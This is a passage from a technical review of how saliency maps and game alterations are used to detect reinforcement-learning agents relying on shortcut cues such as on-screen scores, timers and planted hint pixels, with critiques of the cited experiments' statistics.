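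Zahavy and colleagues were early to suspect that agents used the on-screen score as a cue. Breakout has two walls of bricks, worth 448 points each, and by their account only the score distinguishes the second screen from the first. The best agents of the time scored about 450 of a possible 896 points, so they seemed to clear the first wall and then fail to clear the second, though the task was the same. Reliance on the score's digits could explain this failure, and gradient maps from several games showed that the networks' value estimates were sensitive to those digits.

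Zahavy and colleagues suggested training an agent without the score's pixels but did not do so. The agents may have had a problem other than the score, since the one Zahavy's team studied struggled with the last few bricks and may seldom have seen a second wall. A programmer could separate the two explanations by resetting the displayed score to zero when the second wall appears. The screen would then look as it did at the start, so an agent that had trouble only with the digits should clear the second wall as easily as the first.

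### When a counter is legitimate information

An agent often needs a counter to predict its future reward, even when the counter doesn't affect which move it should make next. Suppose a game lasts 100 steps and a competent player scores a point every 10 steps. After 20 steps the player can expect 8 more points, and after 80 steps only 2. The player must know the time to make that estimate, but the best way to dodge an enemy is the same at both moments.

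The dueling network, a variant of the deep Q-network, has one stream of layers for the value of the situation and another for the advantage of each action over the others. *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) includes maps of both streams for the driving game Enduro. The value stream responded to the road, to the horizon, where new cars appear, and to the score. The advantage stream responded when a car was immediately in front. This fits the two streams' roles, but the maps cover only two moments of play.

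Many agents use the same layers to estimate value and to choose actions, so tracking time for the first task can harm the second. *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) found that the value estimates of a PPO agent trained on 200 levels changed almost linearly with the number of steps played. Accurate estimates require this, but the details that help a network work out how much of a training level remains can also influence its choice of action. Separating the two tasks gave accurate estimates and better play in new levels.

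Sometimes the counter should affect the action too. The set of claims that Atrey and colleagues collected includes several that Yang and colleagues made in 2018 about another Enduro agent. The player has to overtake a set number of cars each day, and a board shows how many remain. When 13 were left, the map's focus moved from the cars to the board. Once the agent had reached the target, flags became salient and it stopped driving, because it could earn nothing more until the next day. Yang and colleagues also thought that it recognised dawn by the colours of the sky and mountains and got ready to race.

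They tested none of these claims. Recolouring the mountains would test the claim about dawn, and Delfosse and colleagues later used colour changes this way in other games. Drawing the flags too early would test the claim about stopping, but if the agent stopped, a sensible person might make the same mistake, since the flags are reliable in the real game. An intervention can show that an agent relies on a cue, but to call the cue spurious we also need to know whether it will stay connected with what matters wherever the agent is going to play.

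### Changing the score in Amidar

Atrey and colleagues tested whether an A2C agent used the score in Amidar, a game like Pac-Man in which the player must cover a network of passages while avoiding enemies. The agent's saliency map nearly always highlighted the yellow figure that marks the player's position. To the researchers' surprise, it often highlighted the score just as strongly.

They considered two explanations. The agent might have learned to associate a rising score with more reward, or it might have built up something like a lookup table from scores to next moves, which could work because Amidar is deterministic. Following their template, they tested the claim that the score is salient, so the agent has learned to use it as a guide to the board and therefore follows similar paths from game to game.

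They changed the displayed score in four ways:

- resetting it to zero every 5 to 20 steps;
- replacing it with a random number from 1 to 200 every 5 to 20 steps;
- holding it at one number from 0 to 200 for the whole game;
- starting it at 3,000 and lowering it by 1 to 20 points at every step.

For each change, they recorded the reward and the saliency in a box around the score, averaging over 50 samples of the first 1,000 steps. Their main maps used object saliency, which paints over an object with the background colour and measures the change in the network's output.

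All four changes affected the agent's reward, some more harmfully than others, usually because the agent died early. Atrey and colleagues single out two as damaging, both of which made the score jump around. Yet with every change, the score's saliency followed almost the same pattern over time as in the normal game. The researchers concluded that saliency leaves the agent's behaviour "underdetermined", because similar maps accompanied quite different play.

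They also checked whether the reward and the saliency departed from normal at the same moments. The correlations were weak:

| Type of map | Lowest correlation | Highest correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Object | 0.04 | 0.27 |
| Blur | −0.10 | −0.02 |
| Gradient | 0.15 | 0.29 |

Even the highest correlation, 0.286, means that one quantity accounts for only about 8 per cent of the variation in the other. The paper describes the object-map correlations as statistically insignificant for all but one of the changes, but its table gives p-values below 0.001 for three of the four. These low p-values are weak evidence for the maps, because they match a calculation that treats the 1,000 steps as independent observations, and successive moments of a game are not independent. Atrey and colleagues also set the saliency to zero after an agent died and kept its reward at the last value. An early death therefore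 lowers both saliency and reward relative to a normal game, which could produce some correlation by itself.

The maps correctly marked the score as something the agent used, since changing the score changed how well it played. The new digits were unfamiliar in combination with the rest of the screen, but an agent that ignored the score would not have been affected. The maps could not show which changes to the score would matter. Painting over the score measures how much the output depends on having any number there, so a number that doesn't affect play can be as salient as one that severely disrupts it.

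The lookup-table claim has been only partly tested, because it concerns the agent's path and Atrey and colleagues measured rewards. A researcher could test it by showing the agent a score from an earlier stage and comparing its next turns with those it made when it really had that score. If the agent makes the same turns from the same place on the board, even though it has already covered those passages, it is probably using the score as a guide.

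### The clock and the clouds in Sonic

The clearest evidence that an agent can rely on an on-screen counter comes from a non-Atari game, *Sonic the Hedgehog*, in which the player runs and jumps through long levels, mostly towards the right. In *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019) trained agents on 47 levels, rewarding them for horizontal progress, until they earned 5,000 points. Blur maps highlighted the timer in the top left corner, along with clouds and background textures.

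In the first of two tests of the scoreboard, which includes the timer, Song and colleagues trained an agent that saw only the scoreboard, and it too reached 5,000 points. If a level always unfolds in the same way, an agent can use the time to decide when to jump. But part of the reward may have required no information, since an agent can make some progress just by running right and jumping. Such an agent would get stuck in places like Labyrinth Zone. *Gotta Learn Fast* (2018), which introduced the Sonic benchmark, shows that the player there has to go left for a while and lose reward before getting any further. An agent trained on a blank screen would have shown how much the scoreboard added, but Song and colleagues report no such comparison.

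They also covered the scoreboard with a black rectangle during training and tested the agents on 11 new levels. They did this with both NatureCNN, which follows DeepMind's Atari network, and the deeper IMPALA network.

| Network | Test reward, scoreboard visible | Test reward, scoreboard covered | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| NatureCNN | 1,052 | 1,141 | 8% |
| IMPALA | 1,130 | 1,250 | 11% |

The standard deviation between training runs was 40 points, but Song and colleagues don't give the number of runs. With five runs of each kind, the standard error of a difference would be about 25 points (40 × √(2/5)), and both gains would be convincing. With one run of each, it would be about 57 points, and NatureCNN's gain of 89 points could easily be chance.

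The agents still earned far less on the new levels than the 5,000 points they had reached in training, so the scoreboard was evidently not the main obstacle. The training and test scores are not strictly comparable, however, because the test games began at various points within the levels. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that agents struggled to generalise from Sonic's few training levels. Song and colleagues' test was also stricter than the benchmark's own, which allows a million steps of play on each test level.

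To study the problem more generally, they split what the agent sees into two parts:

picture = h( f(s), g(s, θ) )

Here s is the underlying state of the game, such as the positions of the objects, and θ identifies the level. The function f produces features that mean the same in every level, such as the player's character, the monsters and the items. The function g produces features that differ between levels and don't help in a new one, such as the background, and h combines the two into one picture. Observational overfitting occurs when an agent learns to rely on the features from g, which is possible because g also depends on s, so the scenery within a level carries information about the state.

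Suppose s is the distance a car has drifted to the right of the road's centre, and the correct steering is −s. In the training level, f(s) and g(s) both equal s, and the agent steers by

−[ α·f(s) + (1 − α)·g(s) ]

This gives −s whatever the value of α, so training doesn't determine α, much as it didn't determine how much the Pong agent relied on the ball versus the enemy paddle. In a new level where the scenery shifts the other way, g(s) is −s and the steering becomes −(2α − 1)·s. An agent with α = 1 still steers correctly, one with α = 0.5 doesn't steer at all, and one with α = 0.25 steers further off the road.

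Training on more levels helps agents rely less on scenery. Song and colleagues analysed a linear version of the problem in which each level's scenery is unrelated to that of the others. If the weights start at zero, their formulas give the reliable features a share of m/(m + 1) after training on m levels, which is 1/2 for one level and 10/11 for ten. If the weights start at random values, part of those values remains after training, as in the Pong example.

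By this formula, 47 levels would leave only about 2 per cent of the weight on scenery, so the agents' reliance on the clock in Sonic seems puzzling. The explanation may be that the clock doesn't fit Song and colleagues' model well. Their model keeps the rules and layout fixed and changes only the picture. In Sonic, the clock looks the same in every level, as a feature produced by f should, but the layout changes, and with it the right moment to jump. The clouds fit g better, since they drift backwards as the character runs forwards, but Song and colleagues did not test the agents with the clouds covered, so the saliency map is the only evidence that the agents used them.

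Network design may also affect how easily an agent learns from irrelevant features. In a simple control task where the networks received only irrelevant features as input, NatureCNN could memorise 30 levels but not 50. IMPALA could memorise 2 but not 5, and a larger version of IMPALA could not memorise even 2. Yet in Sonic, covering the scoreboard helped IMPALA at least as much as NatureCNN, so IMPALA's difficulty memorising irrelevant features in the simple task did not make it less affected by the scoreboard.

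### Weak agents and distant mountains

Greydanus and colleagues used saliency maps to try to learn why some agents play badly. Their actor-critic agents never matched people at Ms. Pac-Man, Frostbite or Enduro. Ms. Pac-Man and Frostbite seem to be hard for other methods too, since Huber and colleagues chose them as examples of games that deep Q-networks play poorly.

In Ms. Pac-Man, the player eats dots in a maze while ghosts give chase. The saliency maps of several partly trained agents highlighted the corridors but not the ghosts or the player's own figure. Greydanus and colleagues suggested that the agents were using the corridors to work out where they were, since eating the dots changes how a corridor looks. The agents may instead have been responding to the dots themselves, which earn points.

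Because the ghosts were dark on the saliency map, the researchers looked at the rewards and noticed that the agent received zero reward when a ghost caught it. A person can guess that being caught is bad, but the researchers argued that the agent had too little to learn this from. The map was useful here because it led them to something in the rules that anyone could check.

Still, an agent that is caught loses future rewards, even if the reward for being caught is zero. Suppose an agent eats a dot worth one point every five steps, with a discount factor of 0.99. Its discounted future rewards add up to about 20 points, and it loses all of them if the ghost ends the game. An agent can learn from that loss, though less easily than from an immediate penalty. The Pac-Man agent that Zahavy and colleagues studied hid from the ghosts in a corner of the maze, and the rewards they list for that game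 include no penalty for being caught either. The missing penalty may therefore have slowed learning without fully explaining the failure. Greydanus and colleagues report no experiment in which they added a penalty and retrained the agents.

A dark ghost in a single frame is also weak evidence that the agent ignores it, because an enemy's brightness may have little to do with how near it is. Atrey and colleagues examined this relationship in Amidar, where enemies had seemed to them to brighten as they approached the player. Over 1,000 frames, the correlation between an enemy's distance and its brightness in the object maps ranged from −0.30 to 0.12 for the five enemies. When the researchers moved the enemies closer or further away, the correlation stayed between −0.07 and 0.04. In the blur maps, closer enemies were slightly brighter during normal play, with correlations of −0.19 to −0.32,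 but moving them also had little consistent effect.

In Frostbite, the player leaps between floating platforms. Greydanus and colleagues expected the agent to attend to the platform it was about to land on, but the saliency map highlighted the goal at the top of the screen. In Enduro, the map highlighted distant mountains instead of a nearby car, and they guessed that the agent used the mountains to navigate. They wrote that both agents appeared to be stuck on "distractor objects" that prevented them from playing well.

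This is a conjecture about cause, and the maps fit the opposite account equally well. If an agent has not yet learned to respond to cars, whatever else affects its output will dominate its map, even if it does no harm. The highlighted places may also be relevant to play. In Enduro, new cars appear at the horizon, close to the mountains. In Frostbite, the player has to build and enter an igloo, and Yang and colleagues found that their agent's map highlighted the igloo when it was two jumps from completion.

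Covering the mountains would test the conjecture, as covering the scoreboard did in Sonic. If the mountains hold the Enduro agent back, it should improve when it continues training with them painted out. Because the extra training alone might bring an improvement, a second agent should continue training with an equally large patch of empty ground painted out. If the two agents improve equally, the mountains were probably not the problem, and the agent may just have needed more experience with cars.

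## Planted cues: can people find a shortcut from the map?

Nobody knows for certain what the Enduro and Frostbite agents relied on, so nobody can check whether a reading of their saliency maps is right. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting a cue. They train one network that can benefit from the cue and another that can't, then check whether the networks' maps differ, or whether people can tell the networks apart by looking at the maps. Greydanus and colleagues did this with Atari agents and found that the maps helped. Experiments on image classifiers have been less encouraging, especially when people weren't told which cue to look for.

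### Hint pixels

Greydanus and colleagues began with a strong agent, which they called the expert. They added "hint pixels" encoding the expert's most probable action to the top of each frame, then trained new agents to predict the expert's choices from these frames. This training was supervised, meaning that the network received the right answer for every example instead of learning from rewards. Because the hint pixels contained the answer, an agent could copy the expert without using the rest of the frame. They trained control agents the same way but with random values in the hint pixels, so these agents had to use the game itself.

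Training stopped after 3 million frames, when all the agents scored on average at least as well as people. Greydanus and colleagues could not tell the two kinds of agent apart by watching them play, but the saliency maps showed a clear difference in all three games.

The control agents make this result more convincing than a single bright map would be. Both kinds of agent had hint pixels in the same place, so the difference can't have arisen just because the pixels are conspicuous. The blur method also helps, because if an agent ignores the hint pixels completely, blurring them leaves its logits unchanged and the saliency is zero.

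But Greydanus and colleagues report no measurement of the difference, and they don't report scrambling the hints to see how much worse the overfitted agents played. The cue was also unusually strong because the hint was the correct answer, whereas the clock in Sonic only correlates with the right moment to jump.

### The student survey

Greydanus and colleagues surveyed 31 students at Oregon State University to find out whether non-experts could use the maps. The students watched videos of an overfitted agent and a control agent playing Breakout, then watched the same videos with saliency maps added. After each pair, they said which agent had the more robust strategy.

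| Answer | Video alone | Video with saliency map |
|---|---|---|
| Control agent | 35.5% | 58.1% |
| Overfitted agent | 48.4% | 25.8% |
| Can't tell | 16.1% | 16.1% |

The students also said what each agent mainly used to make its decisions. For the overfitted agent, 67.7 per cent named the ball when they had no maps, and the same share named the hint pixels when they had them. Students who had changed their minds about which agent was more robust generally wrote that the first agent attended to "the green dots".

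Everyone saw the plain videos first, so some of the improvement may have come from a second viewing. Some may also have come from students guessing what the researchers wanted to hear, which would not have been hard when one of two nearly identical videos had a glowing strip at the top. A group that watched the plain videos twice would have shown how much a second viewing helps, and another group could have seen the maps from the start.

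The number of students choosing the control agent rose from 11 to 18. The strength of this evidence depends on how many students changed their answer in each direction, which Greydanus and colleagues don't report. If seven switched to the control agent and nobody switched away, chance would produce a split at least this one-sided less than 2 per cent of the time. If ten switched to it and three switched away, chance would do so about 9 per cent of the time.

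The cue was also easy to spot. It sat at the edge of the screen, away from the ball, paddle and bricks. The students had a clean agent to compare with, which people checking a real agent usually don't have. The questions were multiple-choice, so the hint pixels may have been among the listed answers.

Even so, about a quarter of the students thought the overfitted agent was more robust. Only 18 people chose the control agent, so at least three of the 21 who named the hint pixels did not choose it. They may have seen nothing wrong with following a hint that always works. A map can help people notice which cues an agent uses, but they still have to judge whether those cues will remain reliable.

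A later survey, reported in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2021), had a better comparison. Non-experts had to identify which of two Space Invaders agents was flawed, with and without counterfactual images, which are altered frames in which the agent would choose a different action. Another group received a simpler kind of counterfactual explanation, so the researchers could separate the value of their images from the value of having any explanation.

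*GANterfactual-RL* (2023) gives an example of what such images can reveal, using a Space Invaders agent that can't see its own laser cannon. When a program alters a frame so that this agent would do the opposite, it leaves the cannon where it is. For a normal agent, the program sometimes changes the cannon. The planted flaw is a blind spot rather than a shortcut. It is hard to establish from a saliency map because an object can be dark there for several other reasons.

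### Cues that nobody has mentioned

Greydanus and colleagues knew where their cue was. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked what happens when the person checking a network doesn't know. They trained classifiers for three tasks: judging a child's stage of bone development from a hand X-ray, grading arthritis from a knee X-ray, and recognising ten dog breeds. They planted a hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes or a blurred background in the training pictures of one class.

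They confirmed that a classifier relied on the cue before they looked at any explanation. For a cue that goes with class j, they calculated

spurious score = probability that adding the cue changes the answer to j,

using only pictures that the classifier did not already assign to j. If adding the tag to 100 such X-rays moves 90 of them into the tagged class, the score is 0.90. Classifiers that scored above 0.85 counted as dependent on the cue, and those below 0.1 for every cue and class counted as normal.

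Adebayo and colleagues then compared the saliency maps with a measure of visual similarity that equals 1 for identical pictures. They treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. These are the scores for bone development, using ordinary gradient maps and guided backpropagation, a variant that passes back only positive signals:

| Maps compared | Tag, gradient | Tag, guided | Blur, gradient | Blur, guided |
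|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependent classifier and an ideal map of the cue alone, cue in picture | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| Dependent and normal classifier, cue absent | 0.37 | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.64 |
| Dependent and normal classifier, cue in picture | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.51 |

The first row covers someone who already suspects the cue and looks at a picture that contains it. The maps highlight the tag reasonably well but fail on the blurred background.

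In the second row the cue is missing, as it might be if nobody knew to include it. The guided maps of the two classifiers look much alike, so they would not lead anyone to suspect the cue. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the maps reveal an unknown cue, but the gradient scores are harder to interpret. A similarity of 0.37 means the maps differ quite a lot, either because of the tag or because any two separately trained classifiers produce different maps. A comparison between two normal classifiers would have helped show which explanation is right.

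The last row shows the opposite problem, false alarms, where a normal classifier's map also highlights the tag. For dog breeds, the normal classifiers' gradient maps matched the ideal map of the tag slightly better than the dependent classifiers' maps did (0.76 against 0.71), so a bright tag was no evidence that the classifier used it.

Adebayo and colleagues also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. Participants rated from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely) whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. One group had a warning about possible spurious cues and the other did not. Some saw saliency maps made with SmoothGrad, which averages gradient maps over noisy copies of a picture. Others saw scores for how much the classifier depended on named concepts, or the training pictures that had most influenced its answer, or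 no explanation. The median ratings were:

| Explanation | Normal, no warning | Normal, warning | Dependent, no warning | Dependent, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

People who saw the saliency maps gave the dependent classifier a 3, the middle of the scale, compared with a 4 from those who saw only its answers. Adding a warning did not lower the rating further. Only people who had both a warning and the concept scores rejected the classifier. Calculating a concept score requires someone to choose the concept and collect pictures of it, so this method can expose a tag only after someone has thought to test for tags.

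### Looking at the right pictures

Adebayo and colleagues advise anyone who suspects a visible cue to make maps of pictures that contain it, for the class that the cue goes with. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) illustrates the problem with using a picture that lacks the cue. Its experiment plants a patch in the training pictures and then applies Grad-CAM, a common saliency method, to a misclassified picture without the patch. The map can't highlight the patch because it isn't in the picture. Maps of the training pictures did highlight it.

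The hint pixels were in every frame, so a saliency map from any point in the game could show them. But other cues appear only some of the time. In Video Pinball, the X that seems to send the agent to the left-hand pipe appears only after the fourth pass, so maps from the start of the game would not show it.

The maps may also contain more information than people can see. In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied to Adebayo and colleagues that the latter's similarity scores are difficult to interpret. In a simple test of the same three measures, maps of random noise scored above 0.96 on every one.

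Cardozo and colleagues replaced the human judge with a program. The planted cues were a small square, a stripe, and noise spread over the whole picture. For each cue, they trained 100 classifiers that depended on it and 100 that didn't, using two collections of simple computer-drawn shapes. The program learned from the saliency maps of 70 classifiers of each kind, then had to sort maps from the remaining 60 classifiers by whether the classifier depended on the cue. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

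| Collection of shapes | Square | Stripe | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | 80% | 83% | 72% |
| 3dshapes | 100% | 99.6% | 98.7% |

On 3dshapes the program was almost as accurate with maps of pictures that didn't contain the cue and belonged to a different class. Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing in those maps that would help a person. Relying on a cue evidently changes a network in ways that affect its maps even for pictures without the cue.

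This weakens the claim that maps contain no trace of an unknown cue, but it doesn't show how to find one. The program learned from 140 classifiers that the researchers had already labelled as dependent or normal. Anyone able to train 70 networks to rely on a particular cue already knows that cue, and could test a new network by adding it to a picture. The method would be more useful if a program trained on squares and stripes could also recognise dependence on a different cue, but Cardozo and colleagues report no such test.

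### Bright because it stands out

A more recent experiment focuses mainly on the false alarms that Adebayo and colleagues found. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs in three sets of pictures. In the first set, 80 per cent of the dog pictures and 20 per cent of the cat pictures were partly covered by a translucent watermark, so the watermark was a useful cue. In the second, it appeared on half of the pictures of each animal, so it was useless as a cue. The third set had no watermarks.

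The networks trained on the first set used the watermark. The researchers measured accuracy as the chance that a network rates a random dog picture as more dog-like than a random cat picture. These networks scored 92 per cent when the watermark was still associated with dogs and 79 per cent when it no longer was. Networks trained on the second set scored about 89 per cent in both cases.

Clark and colleagues then made maps by five methods, including two versions of LRP. When a test picture had a watermark, that area of the map was about twice as bright as the map's average, whichever set the network had been trained on. The watermark's presence accounted for 45 to 67 per cent of the variation in brightness, while whether it had been a useful or useless cue in training accounted for at most 3 per cent. Networks trained without watermarks gave them the most weight.

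Part of the reason is that several of these methods multiply a pixel's brightness, measured from black, by how strongly the output responds to it. If the response is 0.5 and a watermark raises the pixel's brightness from 0.4 to 0.8, the pixel's share rises from 0.2 to 0.4, even though the network's response to it hasn't changed. Clark and colleagues tested this by reversing the coding so that dark pixels had the high numbers. The watermarked area then generally became less prominent with three of the five methods. It still stood out with the other two, which seem to respond more to sharp edges.

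They suggest that the same effect may have made saliency maps look better than they are in Atari games, where the important objects stand out against plain backgrounds. The concern is fair, but the LRP rule that Lapuschkin and colleagues used for the lowest layer of their agents leaves out pixel brightness. Their finding about the horse tag also doesn't depend on the map, because they confirmed it by altering photographs.

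Greydanus and colleagues' maps nevertheless separated useful hints from useless ones. This may be because Clark and colleagues did not test any method that blurs or covers parts of the picture. The position of the cue probably mattered too. A control agent could ignore the top of the screen, but the watermark lay over the photograph, so a network that ignored those pixels would also have lost part of the animal.

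A 2025 experiment by Beylier and colleagues suggests that comparing agents helps people find shortcuts. Two of their Pong versions look the same, but the second ball earns rewards in only one of them. The agents' attention differed almost completely between the versions, whereas the maps should have been much the same if they depended only on what stands out on the screen. Gradient and perturbation maps showed the same pattern as LRP. Swapping the balls' colours did not change which one the agents preferred to hit.

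Beylier and colleagues also looked for reliance on a redundant cue in a simulated arm that presses coloured buttons. When the buttons never moved, the agent could find them from the position of its own joints. Agents trained with moving buttons paid more visual attention to them, which is consistent with the other agents having memorised the positions. But the agents with moving buttons had hardly learned the task, averaging −4.5 compared with 76.4 for those with fixed buttons, so the two groups also differed in skill. Moving the buttons for the agents trained with fixed ones would have been a more direct test.

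### Which cues a map can show

A saliency map gives one number for each place in the picture, so it can separate two explanations of an agent's play only if they involve different places. Hint pixels suit saliency maps well because they are compact, they stay at the top of the screen, and a good Breakout player doesn't need them.

A cue is harder to isolate when it moves close to a real game object. With the five-pixel spread that Greydanus and colleagues used, a blur centred on a cue three pixels from the ball reaches the ball at 84 per cent strength. The saliency maps would therefore look very similar whether the agent follows the ball or the cue. The blur's strength at the ball falls to 14 per cent when the cue is ten pixels away, and to almost zero at twenty.

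A sharper map would not help people find a cue that is part of the object. A harder version of the hint-pixel experiment could encode the expert's move in the shade of the ball, with random shades for the control agents. Blurring the ball makes both its shade and its position harder to read, so both groups' maps would probably centre on it, and the students would have nothing like the green dots to notice. A researcher could still tell the agents apart by changing the ball's shade without moving it.

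Some cues, such as lightness, have no particular location that an ordinary saliency map could highlight. In a second experiment, Clark and colleagues darkened half of the animal pictures and lightened half of the vehicle pictures in a training set. Networks trained on these pictures scored 97 per cent, but only 64 per cent when the changes no longer depended on the class, so they relied heavily on lightness. To measure lightness's share of the relevance, Clark and colleagues had to feed it to the network as a separate channel. Even then, for four of the five methods, that share depended mainly on how light the test picture was, and much less on whether lightness had been a useful cue in training.

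People can also miss a cue that has its own distinct place on the screen, because a good player would look there too. This happened with the enemy paddle in Pong.

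## Easier versions of the games: how common are shortcuts?

The tests so far each began with a suspicion about one cue in one game. A research group at the Technical University of Darmstadt instead altered many games and looked for agents whose scores collapsed, without first guessing what the agents relied on. Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues introduced the software for this in *HackAtari* (2024). Delfosse and colleagues then used it for a large comparison in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025).

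Delfosse and colleagues' argument depends on making the games easier. An agent whose score falls when a programmer adds enemies could still have been playing properly, because the game got harder. But if the programmer removes enemies and the agent's score collapses while people score as well as before, added difficulty can't be the reason. The researchers conclude that the agent had been choosing the right actions for the wrong reasons. That conclusion needs more support, because an agent can also fail at an easy game if the game looks unfamiliar.

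### Changing a game through its memory

The source code of the Atari games isn't public, so HackAtari changes the console's working memory while a game is running. To freeze the enemy in Pong, for example, it reads the ball's horizontal speed from memory and, whenever the ball is heading for the agent, overwrites the enemy's vertical position with the previous value. These edits barely slow the game down.

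By 2025 HackAtari offered more than 224 changes in over 33 games. The comparison used 17 games with one to four changes each. The paper's text mentions 30 changes in total, but its results table lists 32. Some changes only affect appearance, such as a red boxer in Boxing. Others remove or stop something dangerous, or restrict what the player can do.

Editing memory can change only what the game stores there, so in practice it mostly disables parts of the game. Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026) note in *JAXtari* that it can't change the ladders in Kangaroo, for example, because their positions are fixed and not stored in memory. They rewrote more than 45 games from scratch, partly so that researchers could change such things directly.

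### The agents and their scores

Delfosse and colleagues tested six kinds of agent that learn from pixels. Four belong to the deep Q-network family: the original, C51, M-DQN (which adds an entropy term to the reward) and i-DQN (which learns a chain of value estimates, each serving as the target for the next). The other two are PPO and IMPALA, an actor-critic method designed to train on many machines at once. The researchers trained the PPO agents themselves and took the other pixel agents from public collections. None of the agents had trained on the altered games.

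Each agent played 30 games of every version, and the reported score is the average of the middle half of the results. To compare versions, the researchers first subtracted what a random player scores in each:

change = [(altered score − random score there) − (original score − random score there)] / |original score − random score there|

Suppose a random player scores 100 in the original game and 250 in the altered game, while an agent scores 1,000 in the original and 400 in the altered game. The agent's lead over random play shrinks from 900 to 150, a change of (150 − 900)/900, or −83 per cent, although its raw score falls by only 60 per cent. A change of −100 per cent means the agent has lost its whole lead over random play.

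These are the raw scores of three of the agents, before and after the change, in the 15 games that people also played:

| Game and change | Deep Q-network | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amidar, player as paint roller | 867 → 71 | 1,052 → 271 | 1,215 → 205 |
| Asterix, Obelix version | 10,212 → 3,812 | 8,588 → 5,594 | 3,543 → 240,218 |
| Bank Heist, two police cars | 1,064 → 0 | 1,062 → 0 | 388 → 0 |
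| Bowling, "top pins" | 34 → 41 | 67 → 80 | 45 → 62 |
| Boxing, player red | 92 → −2 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 |
| Breakout, paddle and ball red | 123 → 4 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 |
| Freeway, cars stopped | 27 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 |
| Frostbite, ice blocks lined up and still | 5,431 → 198 | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 |
| Kangaroo, no monkeys or coconuts | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, different maze | 4,232 → 602 | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 |
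| Pong, enemy frozen | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
| River Raid, firing restricted | 14,030 → 757 | 16,186 → 933 | 17,421 → 1,656 |
| Seaquest, no enemies | 5,916 → 268 | 1,836 → 0 | 951 → 0 |
| Space Invaders, shields moved 3 pixels | 4,173 → 475 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 |
| Star Gunner, no mountains | 59,269 → 50,838 | 29,288 → 15,781 | 166,881 → 171,169 |

By the formula, IMPALA lost more than half its score in 10 of the 15 games. One of these is Bowling, where its raw score rose in the easier version but was still lower than that of random play. Of the other 14 games, IMPALA lost more than half its score in nine, PPO in 11 and the deep Q-network in 13.

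These counts overstate how often a change hurts, because the researchers chose the 15 changes from those that had hurt most agents. In Breakout, for instance, they chose the red paddle and ball rather than the red bricks, with which PPO scored 413 points, compared with 391 in the normal game. On the full list, again without the "top pins", IMPALA lost more than half its score in 15 of 31 cases and the deep Q-network in 22.

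Some agents did much better when a game was made easier. When the flying enemies in Star Gunner stopped moving, IMPALA's score rose from 166,881 to 878,106 and the deep Q-network's from 59,269 to 235,031, while PPO's fell from 29,288 to 4,244. So the claim that agents systematically fail at simplified games is too strong, even for agents whose scores collapse in other simplified games.

It isn't clear why IMPALA held up better than the other agents. Delfosse and colleagues point to its network, which is more complex than the DeepMind design. They say all the other agents used that simpler design, but they write in their appendix that their PPO agents also had an IMPALA-style network. If so, the network alone can't explain the difference between IMPALA and PPO.

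### Agents that receive objects

The same study included PPO agents that receive masked pictures or lists of objects, as in the Pong experiments. To average over games, the researchers scaled scores so that 0 is random play and 1 is expert human play. On a poster, Delfosse and colleagues reported that scores fell by an average of 1.0 to 1.4 for the pixel agents other than IMPALA, 0.5 for IMPALA, and 0.6 or 0.7 for most of the object-based agents. The smallest fall was 0.2, for SCoBots, the kind of agent whose readable rules had exposed the enemy-paddle shortcut.

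Part of this advantage comes from having far fewer points to lose. In normal Breakout, the two kinds of agent that receive object lists scored 38 and 21, compared with 391 for PPO with pixels. The masked agents also trained for 40 million frames instead of 200 million.

The objects did protect agents against changes of colour. When the player in Boxing turned red, PPO with pixels fell from 99 to −1, while PPO with objects drawn as white boxes fell only from 98 to 96, as expected, since the boxes look the same whatever colour the boxer is. The objects did not reliably protect agents against changes to how a game plays. When the cars in Freeway were stopped, one kind of agent with object lists improved from about 31 crossings to 41, but the other fell from 31 to 0.

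### People playing the same versions

To check that the changes didn't make the games harder, Delfosse and colleagues recruited 160 people through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, and kept the results of 128. (Their main text also gives the figure as 134.) Participants were aged 18 to 73, with an average age of 33. Each person practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 minutes while the researchers recorded the scores, and then played the altered version for 15 minutes.

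People generally kept up their scores or improved, except on Ms. Pac-Man and Bank Heist. Neither change clearly makes the game easier, since Ms. Pac-Man has a new maze to learn and Bank Heist has a second police car to avoid. The argument from easier games therefore doesn't apply to them, although every pixel agent tested on Bank Heist fell to zero. Without these two games and Bowling, 12 remain, and IMPALA lost more than half its score in seven of them.

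The human results are less precise than one might expect from 128 people, because only eight or nine played each game. Everyone also played the altered version last, and beginners are usually still improving after half an hour, so practice could hide a modest increase in difficulty. People could adjust during their 15 minutes with the altered version, whereas the agents' weights stayed fixed, so a person's first attempt would be the fairer comparison.

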